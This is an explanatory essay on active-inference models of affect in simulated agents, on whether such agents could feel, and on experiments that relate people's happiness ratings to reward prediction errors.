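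Solms and colleagues describe an agent that first infers which need is most important, given its other needs and the opportunities it expects. It then chooses a policy for meeting that need, compares the results with what it expected, and adjusts its confidence as it goes. It handles its other needs through stock policies, in which its confidence is fixed. Solms and colleagues identify affect with the agent's fluctuating confidence that it is on course to survive.

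The team's two simulations from 2026 use simpler rules. In August, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, gave an agent hunger, thirst and suffocation, which it has to infer from unreliable internal signals. It scores each need from 0 (fully satisfied) to 1 (as bad as possible):

Need = (full level − current level) / full level

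The agent gives priority to the need with the highest expected score. That need's signal is then correct 90 per cent of the time, and the other signals 57 per cent of the time. Without priorities, every signal is correct 65 per cent of the time. Across 11 layouts, the agent survived all 60 steps in 41 per cent of trials with priorities and 20 per cent without them. Giving priority to the least urgent need was worse than having no priorities.

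*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) compares this sharpening of signals with a second mechanism, changing preferences, in which food and water become more valuable as the agent gets hungrier and thirstier. In this simulation the agent can also die from lack of oxygen, and it uses up oxygen when it drinks because it has to go underwater. On the original layouts, the agent completed 56 per cent of an episode with neither mechanism, 83 per cent with sharper signals, 67 per cent with changing preferences and 94 per cent with both. The benefit of changing preferences alone was uncertain, but both mechanisms helped on average across 72 further layouts.

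Both simulations keep the policy precision γ fixed, so neither tests the idea that affect is a change in confidence about policies, as affective charge was for the rat. The first mechanism changes the precision of the senses instead.

An agent with a fixed γ can still be more or less confident in its choice, but its confidence doesn't show how badly off it is. In the October simulation, the value of food is 15 minus the agent's food reserves, which run from 0 to 10, and water is valued the same way. Suppose the agent is one step from both, and ignore oxygen and later steps. With food reserves of 8 and water reserves of 9, food is worth 7 and water 6, so the agent chooses food with a probability of 0.73. With reserves of 2 and 3, the agent is much closer to death, but food is worth 13 and water 12, so the probability is still 0.73.

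### Eight out of ten

Solms and colleagues argue that an animal can't trade one need against another, even when the two are equal. In a burning building, an animal's overheating and suffocation might each stand at 8/10. If these needs were interchangeable, the animal could halve its total need of 16/20 by moving away from the flames, but it would then suffocate. They conclude that an organism must treat its needs as separate categories, and suggest this may be why feelings differ in quality.

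One reading is that intensity exists only within each need. *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) describes a robot with thirst, hunger and curiosity, and calculates the "intensity" of each motivation from how far that need is from its set point. On this reading, thirst at 8/10 is stronger than thirst at 4/10, but we can't say whether it is stronger than suffocation at 6/10.

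A need level has an advantage over most of the earlier measures because it doesn't fade when nothing changes. Thirst can stay at 8/10 for a week. However, Solms and colleagues also tie good and bad to the direction of change, so falling carbon dioxide registers as good and rising carbon dioxide as bad. If valence depends only on direction, constant thirst is neutral, and we again have no way to explain why a steady bad state feels bad.

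The other reading is that the needs share a scale, because the agent can follow only one policy at a time and so has to compare the needs. Solms and colleagues accept that the agent must finally choose by a single number, expected free energy. They add that it calculates this number from a model that keeps the needs separate and ensures that the agent meets each one. In a podcast interview, PRISM's *Mark Solms* (2025), Solms described free energy as "a single common currency" of good and bad, and said the differences in quality come from the separate needs. On this view, hunger and thirst feel different but could be equally bad.

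The burning building rules out a simple sum, but it doesn't rule out every common scale. Suppose each need has a cost of −ln(1 − need), which grows without limit as the need approaches 1:

| State of the agent | Strongest need only | Simple sum | Sum of −ln(1 − need) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffocation 0.8, overheating 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| Suffocation 0.8, overheating 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.22 |
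| Suffocation 0.99, overheating 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.61 |

The last state scores better than the second on the simple sum, even though the agent is about to suffocate. It scores worst of the three on the sum of costs. A single number can therefore indicate an emergency when one need is nearly lethal, however well the agent is doing otherwise.

The first column shows what follows if the agent feels only the need that has priority. Overheating and suffocating together would feel no worse than suffocating alone. Feelings would also switch abruptly. If hunger is at 0.80 and thirst rises from 0.79 to 0.81, felt thirst jumps from 0 to 0.81 and felt hunger drops from 0.80 to 0.

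The simulations support a common scale, at least for making choices. The August agent compares its needs as fractions of their ranges. When two needs are tied at 0.8, it gives priority to whichever comes first in the program's list. Its planner then scores each policy by summing expected log preferences across all needs.

But a common scale requires exchange rates between needs, and the modellers set them. Here is the agent of Hodson and colleagues when each of its needs is at 8/10 of the limit:

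| Need | Limit (steps) | Value of the resource at 8/10 | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 22 | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| Water | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Sleep | 25 | 20 | 5 |

By value, sleep is the most attractive, although lack of water would end the trial sooner. The August rule would treat the three needs as equal. A rule based on the time left would put water first. (The agent can partly correct for its preferences by planning up to nine steps ahead and foreseeing the penalty.)

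Unlike the overall scale of an agent's preferences, these exchange rates have clear effects on behaviour. If a modeller doubles only the value of water, the agent will give up more food for water. An observer could work out how one agent trades its needs against each other. It is less clear whether those trades measure intensity, because urgency affects them too. A diver with a bad toothache who is short of air will deal with the air first, even if the toothache currently feels worse, because she could die within minutes.

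### Where the scale ends

| Simulation | Range of each need | What happens at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Hodson and colleagues | Food 22 steps, water 20, sleep 25 | Penalty of −500, and the trial ends |
| Grimbly and colleagues, August | Six levels each for hunger, thirst and suffocation | Hunger and thirst end the trial, but suffocation doesn't |
| Grimbly and colleagues, October | 0 to 10 for hunger and thirst, 0 to 6 for oxygen | Any of the three ends the trial |

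Hodson and colleagues chose their limits heuristically, to give the agent time to learn without letting it wait in one place for the right season to return. When they raised the limits to 30 steps, agents at first guessed the season instead of going to the hill, because a wrong guess was no longer likely to be fatal. For one set of learning runs in the October study, Grimbly and colleagues let hunger and thirst range up to 15 instead of 10.

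The model's structure prevents the fraction from exceeding 1, but this only means that a need can't be worse than the worst level in the model. It doesn't imply that the worst hunger is as intense as the worst suffocation, and the sum of costs in the earlier table has no maximum.

Before the edge, Hodson and colleagues' agent values every outcome between −1 and 25. At the edge, the penalty lowers the minimum value to −500, which makes the range about twenty times wider. The wallet agent's measure of valence can't exceed the range of log preferences, so if someone added it to this agent, the worst possible feeling would also become about twenty times stronger.

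We may learn little about the size of this penalty from the agent's behaviour. In the October study, Grimbly and colleagues varied it over two orders of magnitude and still found the pattern they were checking for, that changing preferences reduced survival on the layouts where the agent had already been coping well. An observer who saw only that pattern couldn't tell whether the worst outcome was worth −50 or −5,000.

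Solms and colleagues say that an agent that misjudges its needs moves "toward its own oblivion" and registers this as distress. In the early version, however, the agent starts the next trial with everything it has learned. Hodson and colleagues ran up to 200 trials in a row and put "death" in quotation marks. The penalty affects the agent's plans, but the end of a trial doesn't destroy the program.

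In the August simulation, suffocation is the only active need that can stay at its maximum, because the agent survives it. The need could stay at that level for as long as the agent remained in the water. Maximum hunger ends the trial at once. If need levels measure intensity, the modeller's decision about what is lethal also determines how long the most intense feelings can last.

### The place preference test

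Animals learn to spend time where they have found food, but this doesn't require feelings, since they could have evolved to follow nutrients. The result is more interesting when the reward is a drug with no nutritional value. Zebrafish come to prefer places where they have received drugs such as cocaine or morphine, and many researchers infer that they like the feeling. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference on non-human consciousness in Kathmandu, experts chose this "hedonic place preference" test as the single most convincing one.

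Solms and colleagues propose a version for their agent but report no experiment. They predict that the agent would return to a place whose signals used to accompany relief from a need, even after the relief had stopped. The signals would lead the agent to infer that it could reduce the need there, and it would prioritize that need while it stayed. Eventually the unmet need would grow strong enough to override the misleading signals, and the agent would leave.

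Solms and colleagues compare this agent with two imaginary "zombies", which feel nothing. One immediately detects that cocaine has no nutrition and stops visiting. The other has a faulty sensor that registers cocaine as nutritious, so it keeps returning until it runs out of fuel. Since the second zombie passes the test without feeling anything, they conclude that passing isn't enough to show that an agent has subjective experience.

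Judging by the agent of Hodson and colleagues, a third kind of agent might pass. It knows exactly how hungry it is, but its preferences are for observing food, and the value of that observation equals its hunger timer. If one square produced the "food" observation without resetting the timer, the observation would be worth 10 after ten steps and 15 after fifteen, so the square would become more attractive the longer the agent went without food. Under the printed rule, the agent would keep returning to the square until it starved, without being mistaken about its hunger.

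An actual experiment would therefore need controls to separate these explanations. It could compare an agent that infers its needs from unreliable signals with one that reads its needs exactly, giving both the same preferences and the same misleading square. If both returned to the square equally often, there would be no evidence that uncertainty about needs caused the behaviour.

### Whether any of it is felt

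Solms and colleagues expect critics to say that the test would show only a hijacked reward signal. They reply that human addiction is also a hijacked reward signal, and that it would be unreasonable to demand behaviour with no cause or programming. Because we can't observe another mind directly, they think we should ask whether the mechanism is a plausible basis for feeling. They no longer need the drug for this, since an agent that is pushed away from its preferred state and has to infer its own condition would do just as well.

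In the proposed mechanism, things are good or bad for the agent itself, its needs differ in kind, and only some of them get priority. The agent also has a Markov blanket, a boundary that lets it learn about its body and world only through its senses and affect them only through its actions. The wallet agent also has to infer what it can't see, so the blanket and the uncertainty don't distinguish this agent from the others. The argument therefore relies mainly on the needs and how the agent prioritises them. The agent can't report its feelings, and its uncertainty is a property of its beliefs, not something it observes.

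Attributing feeling to such an agent assumes that the right functional organisation is enough for feeling, whatever the system is made of. David Chalmers argued that explaining a cognitive function doesn't automatically explain why experience accompanies it. Solms and colleagues answer that feeling is different from vision or memory, because an unfelt feeling would be a contradiction. But that follows from the meaning of the word "feeling", and it doesn't show that a program which monitors and prioritises needs has feelings. The program might regulate its needs in the same way without feeling anything.

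Solms told PRISM that the point isn't merely verbal, and cited evidence from the brainstem. Damage to as little as two cubic millimetres of the brainstem can cause a coma, electrical stimulation there produces intense emotions, and children born without a cortex still laugh and cry in response to events. This evidence supports the view that feeling is basic to consciousness in humans and other animals. It doesn't show whether the same functions would be enough in a computer, since everyone in these studies has a living brain.

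In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth questions whether computation is enough for consciousness. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Solms and colleagues reply that Seth bases affective consciousness on active inference and related principles, which don't require biological material. They also quote him conceding that robots with bodies could have real forms of self-regulation, though not autopoiesis, the process by which living things produce and maintain themselves. They cite work by Friston as evidence that engineers could reproduce autopoiesis too.

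Seth's concession is about physical robots that have to maintain their energy and structure, whereas the current agent's hunger is a number in a simulated world. Solms accepts that the agent should eventually have real needs, such as power, a safe temperature and undamaged parts, and he intends to give it a physical body. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) describes a similar virtual agent that tries to "stay alive", but calls such terms "illustrative" because the agent has no body.

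Active inference doesn't settle the dispute. In *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) start from the framework's basic commitments, which are that an organism has a generative model, perceives by reducing variational free energy, and chooses actions by reducing expected free energy. They say these commitments are not in themselves a theory of consciousness, and they look for a minimal theory in the assumptions shared by models of well-studied conscious phenomena. They avoid speculating about why consciousness evolved, and focus more on the properties of systems that show phenomena associated with consciousness than on how consciousness emerges.

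Friston and Seth both co-wrote that paper. *How and Why Consciousness Arises* (2018), which Friston wrote with Solms, proposes sufficient conditions for attributing feeling to a system. Researchers can therefore use the same equations and disagree about whether an agent that follows them feels anything.

Solms and colleagues are cautious in places, saying that they hope to provide a clue and that agents like theirs "may plausibly be said to feel something". They want other researchers to agree on the tests in advance, so that critics can't change the standard after an agent passes. In 2025, Solms expected the agent to pass some of the core tests within three to five years. His team was also building a virtual-reality version of the grid in which people could search for the same resources and report how they felt.

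## Whether people's reports follow the modelled quantities

A virtual-reality grid like the one Solms's team is building would let researchers compare an agent's internal numbers with what people say they feel. Researchers have rarely made that comparison for the quantities in the earlier models, and no study published by late 2026 appears to have fitted affective charge or policy precision to people's trial-by-trial ratings of their feelings.

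Researchers have usually estimated precision from choices instead. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, for example, estimated each person's prior precision and liking for various snacks from their choices. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* (Krupnik, 2024) offers a conceptual model in which charge helps regulate how capable a person feels, and suggests looking for the brain mechanisms in fatigue and depression.

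### Precision and the midbrain

The main human evidence for policy precision comes from a brain-imaging experiment. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2014) scanned 26 people and analysed data from 24. In each game, the player saw a low offer of 9 to 35 pence and could accept it or wait for a high offer of 80 pence. Waiting was risky because the low offer could disappear and leave the player with nothing. As a game went on, the high offer became less likely and losing everything became more likely. The players practised for an hour beforehand, so they had little left to learn about the odds.

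Schwartenbeck and colleagues fitted an active inference model to each player's choices and used it to calculate precision, here the player's confidence of ending up with the high offer, at every step. Activity in two midbrain areas that contain most of the brain's dopamine neurons rose and fell with precision. Expected reward and the current offer explained no additional activity there once the analysis included precision.

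*Born to act* cites this experiment as evidence that bursts of dopamine encode fluctuations in precision, "which can be read as affective charge dynamics". The experiment supports that reading less strongly than it supports the link with precision itself. Charge corresponds to a change in precision, and when Schwartenbeck and colleagues tested for effects of such changes, none remained significant after correction for searching the whole brain. They also set precision to zero once a player had accepted an offer or lost it. The analysis therefore couldn't compare the confidence of someone who had just secured 80 pence with that of someone who had just lost everything, although players probably felt most at these moments.

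The fitted model also has a ceiling. Its precision is

γ = α / (1 + D)

where D is the expected mismatch between likely and desired outcomes, and α is the person's prior precision. A mismatch can't be negative, so γ can't exceed α. The average α was 18.6, which means that a typical player's precision would be 18.6 with no mismatch, 9.3 with a mismatch of 1 nat, and close to zero with a very large one. The existence of the ceiling is structural, but its height comes from the estimate of α.

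That estimate depends on how strongly the model assumes people want money. Schwartenbeck and colleagues let this sensitivity vary around a prior guess of 1, and the fitted value stayed within 0.01 of that guess for 21 of the 24 players. The choices evidently provided little information about how much most players cared about the money, which reflects the difficulty, described earlier, of separating preferences from precision.

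### Wanting and liking

Nobody in the experiment rated a feeling, so the result is relevant to how strongly people felt only if midbrain dopamine is related to the strength of feelings. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson gave a well-known reason to doubt this link when they distinguished wanting a reward from liking it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food, but they still show the facial reactions to sugar that normally accompany a pleasant taste. Dopamine therefore seems to follow wanting more closely than liking. A player who is confident of getting 80 pence may be strongly motivated to wait without yet enjoying anything.

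The separation isn't complete in people. In one drug experiment, raising dopamine increased the well-being people got from receiving rewards. Dopamine may contribute to pleasure, or it may strengthen some earlier process that pleasure depends on.

Brain imaging that does include ratings suggests the second possibility. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014), 26 people gambled in a scanner and regularly reported how happy they were. During each gamble, activity in the ventral striatum, which receives signals from dopamine neurons, was related to the next happiness rating. While people considered how happy they were, their answer was related to activity in the right anterior insula but not in the ventral striatum.

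### An equation for happiness

The same experiment produced the closest thing to a tested equation for momentary feeling. On each trial, a player chose between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three trials, the player moved a slider to answer the question "How happy are you right now?", and the computer converted the position to a number from 0 to 100. Rutledge and colleagues modelled the answers as

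Happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ dᵏ CR + w₂ Σ dᵏ EV + w₃ Σ dᵏ RPE

CR is a certain reward the player chose, EV is the expected value of a gamble the player chose, and RPE is the reward prediction error, which is what the gamble paid minus its expected value. The sums run over all trials so far, and k is how many trials ago each event happened. The forgetting factor d lies between 0 and 1, so older events count for less. The four weights and d differ between people.

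The average d was 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had only 8 per cent of the effect of £1 won just now. All three kinds of event raised happiness when they were positive, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values. The equation explained 47 per cent of the variation in a typical person's ratings. Players started with £20 and ended with about £28.50 on average, but their average happiness fell from 60 to 54, which could have been due to chance.

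Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in two more laboratory groups of 22 and 21 people, and in 18,420 people who played a short version on their phones. They also used the weights from the scanner group to predict the ratings in these three experiments, which is a stricter test than fitting new weights to everyone. The predictions explained at least 23 per cent of the variation for the median person.

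The prediction error term closely resembles the valence of the agent that looks for its wallet, where valence is the utility the agent gets minus the utility it expected. But the other two terms, for certain rewards and expected values, make an important difference. Suppose each of them has a weight of 5 points per pound, and prediction errors have a weight of 8. A gamble is equally likely to pay £2 or nothing, so its expected value is £1.

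| | Expected value | Prediction error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins £2 | +5 | +8 | +13 |
| Wins nothing | +5 | −8 | −3 |
| Average | +5 | 0 | +5 |

The wallet agent's valence would average zero over many such gambles. Here, the average is positive, and the effects of recent trials add up. If the player gambles on every trial and d is 0.61, happiness settles at an average of 5 / (1 − 0.61), or about 13 points, above its baseline. Choosing a certain £1 every time would raise it by the same amount.

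The equation can therefore represent a steady good or bad state. Someone who received the same certain loss on every trial would stay below baseline while the losses continued, whereas several of the simulated agents would return to neutral. The forgetting factor also makes the effect level off, at a ceiling that depends on the weights, d and the amount of money at stake. A d of 0.99 would raise the ceiling for the £1 stream from 13 points to 500, far beyond the end of the slider.

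The experiments lasted a few hours at most, so they can't show whether a steady state would hold for months. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that people might adjust their expectations if rewards stayed higher or lower for a long time, which would fit the finding that people often adapt to lasting changes in their lives.

### What charge would predict in a gamble

These experiments weren't designed to test affective charge, but one consequence is easy to derive for a choice between nothing for certain and a gamble that wins 65 pence or loses 36. In the rat simulation, charge depends on how an observation changes the agent's beliefs about which policy it is following. Winning 65 pence and losing 36 pence each have a probability of 0.5 if the agent gambled and zero if it didn't. They are equally good evidence that it gambled, so they produce the same charge. That charge is zero if the agent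 already knows it gambled.

People rate themselves happier after winning, so if each gamble is independent of the others, their ratings can't follow charge. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that charge leaves out good and bad news that doesn't affect a person's plans.

Charge is more likely to match people's reports when a result helps with the next decision. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on races between two cars. In one version, the better car won 80 per cent of the time throughout. In the other, the cars swapped roles every 20 trials. The prize for each car was random and shown before the bet, so players could learn what to do later from which car won, but not from the size of the prize.

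Players took the size of the prize into account when they placed their bets, but their happiness followed their surprise at winning or losing more closely than their surprise at the number of points they got. If a player put the chance of winning at 0.8, a win counts as a surprise of +0.2 and a loss as −0.8, whatever the size of the prize. A model with this surprise and the estimated chance of winning explained about 60 per cent of the variation in happiness ratings.

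This gives some support to measures based on what an agent learns about its plans, and some evidence against utility surprise, which should grow with the prize. However, the stakes were only points in a game, so the result may not hold for large losses, such as losing a house. Happiness also didn't simply follow learning. When the cars kept swapping roles, players' learning rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47, but their happiness depended on about as many past trials as before. Blain and Rutledge did not calculate affective charge, although a researcher could do so from the same kind of data.

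### How well the equation has held up

The original result has replicated fairly well. Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) preregistered and ran a replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists this attempt as successful, with the results "mostly confirmed", in its entry for the original paper, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*.

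Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, used a version that also allows happiness to drift over time. It explained 64 to 69 per cent of the variation in three groups totalling 1,026 people, and 47 per cent among 116 patients with affective disorders. In every group, prediction errors again had a larger weight than expected values. The good fit is partly due to the model's flexibility, since it has six adjustable numbers for each person and the game included only about 36 ratings.

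*The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) later extended the equation, finding that happiness also depends on what a partner receives. Unequal results lowered average happiness even when they favoured the person giving the rating. Charge in the trust game cannot account for this effect because it depends only on how well the agent predicted its partner.

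Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026) present a more serious challenge in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*. They tested 163 healthy volunteers twice, two weeks apart, with a lottery, a general-knowledge quiz and a set of puzzles whose feedback the experimenters secretly controlled. The best-fitting model used the results and left out people's expectations. Mood also correlated slightly more strongly with recent results than with recent prediction errors. The expectations in the quiz and the puzzles were rough estimates, which may have understated the role of prediction errors, but the lottery showed the same pattern.

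The correlations between mood and the last three results were small, averaging 0.08 in the lottery, 0.21 in the quiz and 0.24 in the puzzles. For 46 per cent of people in the lottery, the chosen model did no better than a straight line that did not depend on the results.

How strongly a person's mood responded to feedback was moderately stable, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.62 between the two sessions. This suggests that the weight on feedback reflects something about the person and not just chance variation in one session. It could reflect how strongly the person feels or how they use the scale.

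### What a slider can't show

A slider from 0 to 100 has a maximum, but the feeling it measures may not. The equation of Rutledge and colleagues ignores the ends of the scale, so a large enough win would produce a predicted happiness above 100. Carrillo and colleagues deal with this by passing the modelled mood, m, through an S-shaped curve. Converted to a slider from 0 to 100, their rule is

Rating = 100 / (1 + exp(−c × m))

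where c sets how steep the curve is. With c = 1, the ratings are:

| Modelled mood m | Rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 73 |
| 2 | 88 |
| 4 | 98 |
| 8 | 99.97 |

We can read the table in two ways. Perhaps the feeling is m, which has no limit, and people compress it to fit the slider. Or perhaps the feeling itself levels off, and people report it accurately. Both accounts predict the same rating for every event, so we couldn't determine which is true from ratings alone, however many we collected.

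The units of m are also arbitrary. A mood of 2 with c = 1 gives the same rating as a mood of 1 with c = 2. Carrillo and colleagues fixed c in advance because the ratings can't determine both c and the weights that set the size of m. The same problem arose with preferences and policy precision, where an observer could see only their product.

Removing the slider's upper limit wouldn't solve this. If people could name any number for their happiness, someone who answered 200 might feel twice as happy as someone who answered 100, or might just prefer larger numbers. Even one person's use of a scale can change with the setting. A player who marks "very happy" after winning £3 would presumably agree that a wedding or the birth of a child could feel better.

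Comparisons between people have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues separated symptoms specific to depression from those specific to anxiety and from general distress. People with more of the depression-specific symptoms had moods that responded less to prediction errors, including among the patients, where the correlation was −0.22. Their feelings may have been weaker, but the data would look the same if they felt as strongly as anyone else and moved the slider less. Wang and colleagues' extra analyses, including one of 46,204 phone users, didn't support differences in scale use as an explanation, but they still recommend tasks that control for them better.

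Some studies remove these differences before fitting a model. Blain and Rutledge rescaled each person's ratings to have the same average and spread. This is a sensible way to study which events change happiness, but it makes a person whose ratings ranged from 45 to 55 look the same as one whose ratings ranged from 0 to 100, so the fitted model can't show which of them felt more.

### Is intensity a distance?

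Happiness ratings cover only one axis of the circumplex. The idea that intensity depends on both axes has a longer history in psychology. In 1994, Rainer Reisenzein developed a version of pleasure-arousal theory in which the mixture of pleasure and arousal determines the kind of emotion, and their amounts determine its intensity. Distance from the centre of the circumplex is one way to calculate that intensity.

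In 2013, Peter Kuppens and colleagues examined how arousal relates to valence, using eight sets of ratings from laboratories and daily life. On average, arousal was somewhat higher when people felt very good or very bad than when they felt neutral, but the relationship was weak and varied greatly from person to person. If arousal always rose as feelings became better or worse, the choice of formula would hardly matter, because valence, arousal and distance would put feelings in nearly the same order.

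The weight given to each axis can therefore change which feeling counts as stronger. Suppose Ben's valence is −0.8 and his arousal is 0.1, while Carla's valence is −0.5 and her arousal is 0.6. Their distances from the centre are almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.78. If the arousal values are doubled, Ben's distance is 0.82 and Carla's is 1.30. Only a separate rating of intensity could show which weights are right, or whether any fixed weights work for everyone.

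People can rate how intense their emotions are. Gal Raz and colleagues (2016) studied people watching films that made them sad, afraid or angry, and found that connections between certain brain networks strengthened as the reported emotion became more intense. This pattern held across different emotions, which supports treating intensity as something emotions share. We can't tell from this result whether distance on the circumplex would have predicted the same ratings.

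### Testing the search and driving models

Neither Pattisapu and colleagues nor Schumann and colleagues compared their agents' emotions with people's moment-by-moment ratings. Experiments that collect such ratings could test both models, ideally at moments when the candidate measures disagree.

In the search, people could look for an object they had been told was in one of eight boxes. After each empty box, they would rate their valence, their arousal and the overall strength of their feeling. In the earlier example with eight locations, valence worsened over the first five while distance from the centre fell. If people reported stronger feelings as the search went on, the size of valence would be a better measure of intensity than distance. If they reported weaker feelings while their valence worsened, distance would gain some unexpected support.

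The driving model's arousal falls when a crash changes from possible to certain, so that is the critical period. People in a driving simulator could rate their arousal continuously or, since few could work a slider while trying to brake, rate each moment afterwards while watching a recording. If their arousal kept rising after the crash became unavoidable, it couldn't be a measure of uncertainty about whether the crash would happen.
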